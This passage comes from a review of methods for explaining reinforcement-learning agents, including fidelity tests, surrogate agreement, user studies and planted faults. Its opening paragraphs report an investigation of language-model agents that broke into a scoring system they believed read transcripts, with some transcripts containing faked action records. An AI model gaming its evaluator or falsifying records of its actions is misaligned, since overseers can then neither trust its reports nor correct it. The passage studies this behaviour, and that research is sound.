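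As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were wrong about the scorer, which never read transcripts. A simulation of the real scoring would have shown no reason for the break-in, because the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. This is the kind of realistic mismatch between belief and environment that Yau and colleagues' reviewers had asked for.

The percentages are much less certain than the general conclusion. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the motive labels closely, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to separate. The AI model that read the transcripts made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, and was one of the models involved in the break-in. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, although all the fakes the investigators found were small tests. The agents made little effort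 to disguise their reasoning, which makes it somewhat more trustworthy than the record of their actions. Outside readers can check only part of the reasoning because OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty direct quotations from it.

The investigators also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents. With access, they could have tested the motive directly by restarting agents from saved transcripts, telling some of them how the scorer worked, and counting how many still joined.

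### Which methods carry over

| Method | Use with language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Policy graphs | Carry over, with a language model writing the categories |
| Summaries of episodes | Carry over, but need testing because readers prefer some unhelpful ones |
| Probes and edits | Carry over, with weaker evidence that the agent uses what the probes decode |
| HIGHLIGHTS, APG Gen, VIPER's weights | Need a substitute for the value function |
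| Reward decomposition | Can split GRPO's advantages, which explains training and not single actions |
| Intentions from counts, temporal policy decomposition | Not tried in these studies, but need no value function |
| Belief maps | Not tried in these studies, and would have to count events instead of states |

Luo and colleagues' repeated continuations are the most general substitute for a value function, because they don't need access to the network's weights. But they require a lot of computation. An episode of 15 decisions with four options each would take 2,400 continuations, and the environment has to return to the same point before each one, which a live website can't do.

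Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' intention values would be easy to add to ATLAS, since the Markov chain already gives the probability of reaching success from each node. Belief maps would take more work, but GRPO already runs the agent several times from the same starting point. A developer could count a few chosen events in each of these runs, such as tests passed or files deleted, and average the counts to record what the policy tended to bring about at each stage of training. This record would cover only the starting points of tasks, and it would describe what happened, which may differ from what the agent expected.

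## Testing whether an explanation is true and whether people can use it

An explanation can be true but useless to its reader, or easy to follow but false, so it needs two kinds of test. A fidelity test compares the explanation with the agent and usually needs no participants. A user study measures whether the explanation helps people do something.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. *xSRL* ran both on its policy graphs. One agent's graph predicted only 34% of the agent's actions over about 2,000 steps. But people who saw this graph correctly answered 81% of questions about what the agent would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. People can answer such questions with only a rough idea of the agent, and the participants had also watched videos of it.

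### Comparing a graph or surrogate with the agent

To test a policy graph:

1. Record new episodes that played no part in building the graph.
2. Pick states from these episodes, find each state's node, and follow the arrows for h steps to get a probability for every action.
3. Note the probability the graph gives to the action the agent took h steps later, and average over all the states.
4. Repeat for several values of h, and compare the results with a forecast that uses only how often the agent takes each action.

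For the four-item factory at ε = 1, the graph assigns a probability of 1 to the correct action after "make 3" but only 0.5 to the correct action after that, so a one-step test would miss the fault.

The simple forecast in step 4 guards against scores that look good for trivial reasons. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained surrogates for several agents. One agent took the same action throughout its recorded Ms. Pac-Man games, so every surrogate matched it trivially. *xSRL* reports that one graph correctly identified which of an agent's two policies was in control 94.7% of the time, but one of those policies made most of the decisions.

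A surrogate, like Terra and colleagues' antenna rules, needs a test of both agreement and reward. For a deep Q-network in LunarLander, Qian and colleagues found:

| Surrogate | Same action as the agent | Reward, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% | 46% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features for each action) | 73% | 198% |

They use reward as the main measure, which makes sense for choosing a controller to deploy. But when a policy is meant to explain the agent, earning 198% of the agent's reward is a warning sign, because the policy must be flying differently.

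### Why 95% agreement can mislead

If a surrogate matches the agent on 95% of steps and its errors are independent, its chance of matching the agent for 20 steps in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 78% agreement per step, the chance is under 1%. A 95% chance of matching all 20 steps would require about 99.7% agreement per step.

Real errors tend to cluster, so the per-step figure doesn't determine how many episodes match. With 20-step episodes and 95% agreement overall, the possibilities include:

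| Where the errors occur | Episodes that match throughout |
|---|---|
| All in 5% of the episodes | 95% |
| Independently at every step | 36% |
| Exactly one in every episode | 0% |

In the last case, the surrogate might fail at the one decision that matters in each episode. It is better to measure complete sequences directly, by letting the agent act for 20 steps, recording the surrogate's choice at each step, and counting the runs in which the two never disagree. Measuring agreement separately for the states with the largest differences in Q-value would show whether the errors occur where they do the most harm.

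### Checking feature scores and forecasts

A heat map makes no forecast of behaviour, but its scores imply how much the output should change when the input does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure by Yeh and colleagues that uses this, called infidelity:

infidelity = E[ (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

Here f is the network's output, x is the input, I is the amount subtracted from x, and φ is the list of feature scores. The product φ · I is the output change predicted from the scores, and the square brackets contain the actual output change. Lower values are better.

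The choice of changes can decide which method performs best. For example, the output might be 1 when at least one of the two chess pieces guarding the same square is present, and 0 otherwise. Removing one piece at a time then gives each a score of 0, while Shapley values give each 0.5.

| Scores | Squared error, one piece removed | Squared error, both removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

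The first set of scores does better on a test that removes only single pieces, and the second does better on a test that removes both. An infidelity figure therefore means little unless the researchers also report which changes they tried.

A tester can check a belief map, a reward forecast or any other account of expected outcomes by comparing it with rollouts. The tester starts the agent in the same state many times, forces the first action if necessary, and counts the outcomes with the same discounting as the explanation. For an event that happens about half the time, 100 runs give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 400 runs give about 5.

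A mismatch can mean that either the explanation or the agent's expectation is wrong. Anderson and colleagues found a wrong expectation in an agent that played a simple strategy game, choosing which of four objects to attack. The agent's values included large penalties for damaging friends, even for actions that attacked enemies. But the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option.

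The penalties came from the training method, SARSA, which estimates the value of a policy that takes random exploratory actions, some of which hit friends. The agent stopped exploring after training, but its values still included those penalties. Rollouts of the trained agent would make the explanation look false, even though it matched the agent's values.

Repeating the rollouts with exploration switched on would distinguish the two cases. The agent's exploration rate was 10% at the end of training. If half the objects are friends, the agent hits one by accident in 5% of decisions. Assuming a penalty of 100 points per accident and using the agent's discount factor of 0.9, future accidents would lower a value by up to 45 points. Penalties of about that size in the new rollouts would confirm the explanation.

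### Planting a fault

Researchers can't use rollouts to check whether an explanation gives the right reason for an action, because nobody knows the reason beforehand. They can instead build an agent with a known fault, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. It scored about as well as a normal agent, and people couldn't tell the two apart by watching. The explanations were altered game images in which the agent would have chosen a different action. The ship's position sometimes changed in the normal agent's images but never in the flawed agent's.

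Sixty people watched a full game by each agent and said which one they thought was malfunctioning. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again. Significantly more people identified the flawed agent the second time. Half of the participants saw real frames from recorded games instead of generated images. They also improved, so the benefit didn't depend on the image generator. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) repeated the check on the images alone, without participants, and its examples show the same difference between the two agents.

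Finding a suitable fault took several attempts. An agent that saw half the screen stayed in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers, so both faults were obvious from the agents' behaviour. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were.

The task was also easier than real debugging because participants knew that one of the two agents had a fault and chose its blind spot from four options. Including some pairs in which neither agent has a fault would show how often an explanation leads people to report one anyway.

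### Opinions and performance

Many user studies ask people how well they understood an explanation or how much they trust it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such ratings can't show whether an explanation works, because they record opinions about it. Ratings may also vary with how the questions are worded and who answers them. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to also measure "actionability", an explanation's ability to change what people do.

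They propose different tasks for people who debug agents and people who work alongside them:

| Use | Task or measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predict the agent's next action or actions | Says little about long-term aims |
| Debugging | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Requires several agents trained on different rewards |
| Debugging | Predict what the agent will try to achieve in the next few steps | No agreed definition of such a sub-goal |
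| Debugging | Say what would have to change for the agent to act differently | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
| Teamwork | Complete a task with the agent | Teams may succeed without any explanation |
| Teamwork | Avoid getting in each other's way | Hard to measure |

For both uses, they also suggest recording how long people take, although times vary a lot. An explanation mustn't contain the answer to the test question. If it names the agent's next action, for example, asking people to predict that action tests only whether they read the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that sees no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or using what they already know. They would keep questions about confidence, since a confident misunderstanding can do more harm than having no explanation.

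### Which goal is the agent pursuing?

Towers and colleagues put the goal task into practice with 100 people recruited online. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each pill and for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for every step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every step alive.

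Participants saw a game state with an explanation of what one agent would do there and picked the agent's goal from the four descriptions. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which made 400 answers per kind. Guessing would get 25% of answers right on average, and usually between about 21% and 29% over 400 answers.

The table also shows people's average rating of how well they understood the agent's goal, and the accuracy of the answers they marked "confident" or "very confident", which is calculated from the study's counts.

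| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar training episode | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

People's sense of how well they understood did not reliably indicate how accurate they were. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the description. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but their accuracy with it was the second highest.

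Confidence was little better as a guide to accuracy. People were confident in just over half of their answers, but only 38% of those were correct. Accuracy generally rose with confidence when people were given the videos, but when they were given the description of the next action, only 21% of their "very confident" answers were correct.

The 34.9% score for reward forecasts is due largely to one goal. People recognised "lose a life" 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. "Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so the minus sign was enough to identify it. Anyone who used the sign and guessed among the other three goals would have scored 50% overall, on average. The participants scored well below this, so many of them must have missed the sign or not understood it.

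The description of the next action also seemed to work for one goal, "survive", which people identified correctly 46.5% of the time. However, people chose "survive" for 36% of all the states explained this way, although it was correct for only 25%. Choosing it that often regardless of the state would produce a score of 36% on "survive". Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is playing sensibly.

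The video's advantage is harder to interpret because the video was the only explanation that showed an agent playing. No group watched ordinary clips of the agents, and such clips might have worked just as well.

A test in one game can show that people may feel confident about explanations that reveal almost nothing about an agent's goal, but it can't rank the methods for other games or purposes. If all four goals had used positive rewards, the forecast's score would probably have dropped towards 30%. The saliency map was at a disadvantage because it shows what affected the next action, while the question was about the goal. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people judged whether saliency maps matched a Pac-Man clip they had just watched. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so they could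 connect the maps with the game to some extent.

The study also had practical weaknesses. Some participants found the instructions confusing, and the later part of the survey had no attention checks. The agents sometimes played badly, which made their goals harder to recognise.

The same format can test explanations of language models. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 20 people read sets of four model responses and chose the objective behind them from one true and three false descriptions.

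### Reward bars in two experiments

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much reward decomposition helps. Anderson and colleagues assigned 124 participants with no AI training to see saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither. At each of the same 14 decisions in the strategy game, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations.

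At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions against four basic principles, such as maximising the score. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. But when the researchers pooled the groups to test each explanation separately, people who saw the bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't, while the benefit of the saliency maps fell just short of significance.

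By contrast, no explanation led to the best predictions throughout, and none of the groups improved over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate and people who saw neither were the most accurate. At another, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong. But the bars helped people predict a strategy most found odd, in which the agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy. At all three decisions involving a tank, people who saw the bars predicted better than those who didn't.

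The extra information also had drawbacks. People who saw both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who saw bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps.

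Septon and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They had 127 people judge four highway-driving agents and 159 people judge three Pac-Man agents. Participants saw game states chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random from the agent's play, with or without reward bars. For each pair of rewards, such as speed and staying in the right lane, they said which the agent valued more or whether it valued both equally.

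The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve accuracy overall. People with bars did better, but they were no more confident or satisfied than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos.

The different tasks probably account for much of the disagreement between the two experiments. In the second, the questions were about the same reward types that labelled the bars, so participants could often answer by choosing the tallest bar. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. For Pac-Man, they also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars also displayed. Predicting an attack takes more work because people have to estimate the rewards for each object in a new situation and compare the totals.

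Close calls remained difficult even with the bars. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The share of people who correctly said that it valued speed more was:

| States chosen by | With bars | Without bars |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | 55% | 26% |
| Random selection | 44% | 18% |

With three possible answers, guessing would give 33%, so the clips alone may have misled people. Groups without bars watched videos and groups with bars saw still images, so the bars weren't the only difference. In Pac-Man, no group scored above about 31% when asked whether the agent that preferred blue ghosts valued them more than normal pills.

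The difference in tasks also helps explain why reward forecasts had weak results in the four-goal test. The forecasts gave the size and timing of rewards but not their source, so people had to work out from these what an agent would collect.

Scores from different prediction tasks aren't directly comparable. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) analyses the strategy-game predictions alongside a study with 144 possible actions. A random guess is right 25% of the time in the first and 0.7% of the time in the second.

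### Contrastive or complete?

People often explain events by contrast, so it seems reasonable to describe an agent by how it differs from something the user already knows. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this with decision trees for an agent in a maze. A complete tree had an action at every leaf, while a contrastive tree had one only where the agent differed from a character called Alice, and an instruction to do the same as Alice everywhere else. Participants first memorised Alice's rule: move up if the vertical position is below 10, otherwise move down, and stay put if blocked.

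For each policy, the researchers made both kinds of tree. Each tree matched the policy in at least 99% of sampled states, so any difference in people's performance came from the form of the explanation rather than its fidelity. Small trees had four or five leaves, and large ones had nine or ten. The 51 participants predicted the agent's action at a marked position.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significantly faster |
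|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Neither |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | Neither |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. People also found complete trees easier when they were small. Contrastive trees were not significantly better on any measure, even when they were about half the size of the complete trees.

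The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited for failing the practice questions, so the remaining participants may have been better than average at reading trees. The contrastive trees might also have had an advantage if the complete trees had been much larger.

These results are consistent with the idea that people want answers to "Why this and not that?". In ordinary conversation, the alternative is something the listener already expected. Here, people had learned Alice's rule only a few minutes earlier and had to work out her move themselves. They were also asked what the agent would do, which doesn't require a comparison. When Amitai and Amir asked people to choose the better of two agents, showing where the agents disagreed did help.

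Studies of counterfactual explanations differ for a similar reason. The altered Space Invaders images helped people find a blind spot while they were studying the images. *ACTER* (2024) set a harder task, testing whether people could apply what they had learned to new cases. It showed them highway crashes and explained how different earlier actions would have prevented each one, then tested them on new crashes without explanations. Participants found the action that would have prevented the crash 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.2% for people who had seen explanations they couldn't act on.

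### Running a test of one's own

Some studies are too small to settle whether an explanation helps. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 38 people worked with an agent, and explanations did not improve their immediate performance, but the study was too small to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports 8 of 8 correct predictions with its explanations and 4 of 8 without, and describes its results as exploratory. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 25% to 35%, a study needs about 330 independent answers per group. Several answers from the same person provide less evidence than the same number from different people.

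The test task should match the job the explanation is for. For example, an engineer who has to find faults should look for planted ones, and an operator who has to decide when to take over should predict when the agent will fail. If users will have the explanation at work, participants should have it during the test.

It helps to include a group that sees an explanation of a different agent, as well as a group that sees no explanation. If the group with the wrong explanation does as well as the group with the right one, the benefit doesn't come from the explanation's information about this agent. If its members are just as confident but make more mistakes, users probably won't notice when an explanation is false, so developers will need fidelity tests to catch false explanations before users see them.
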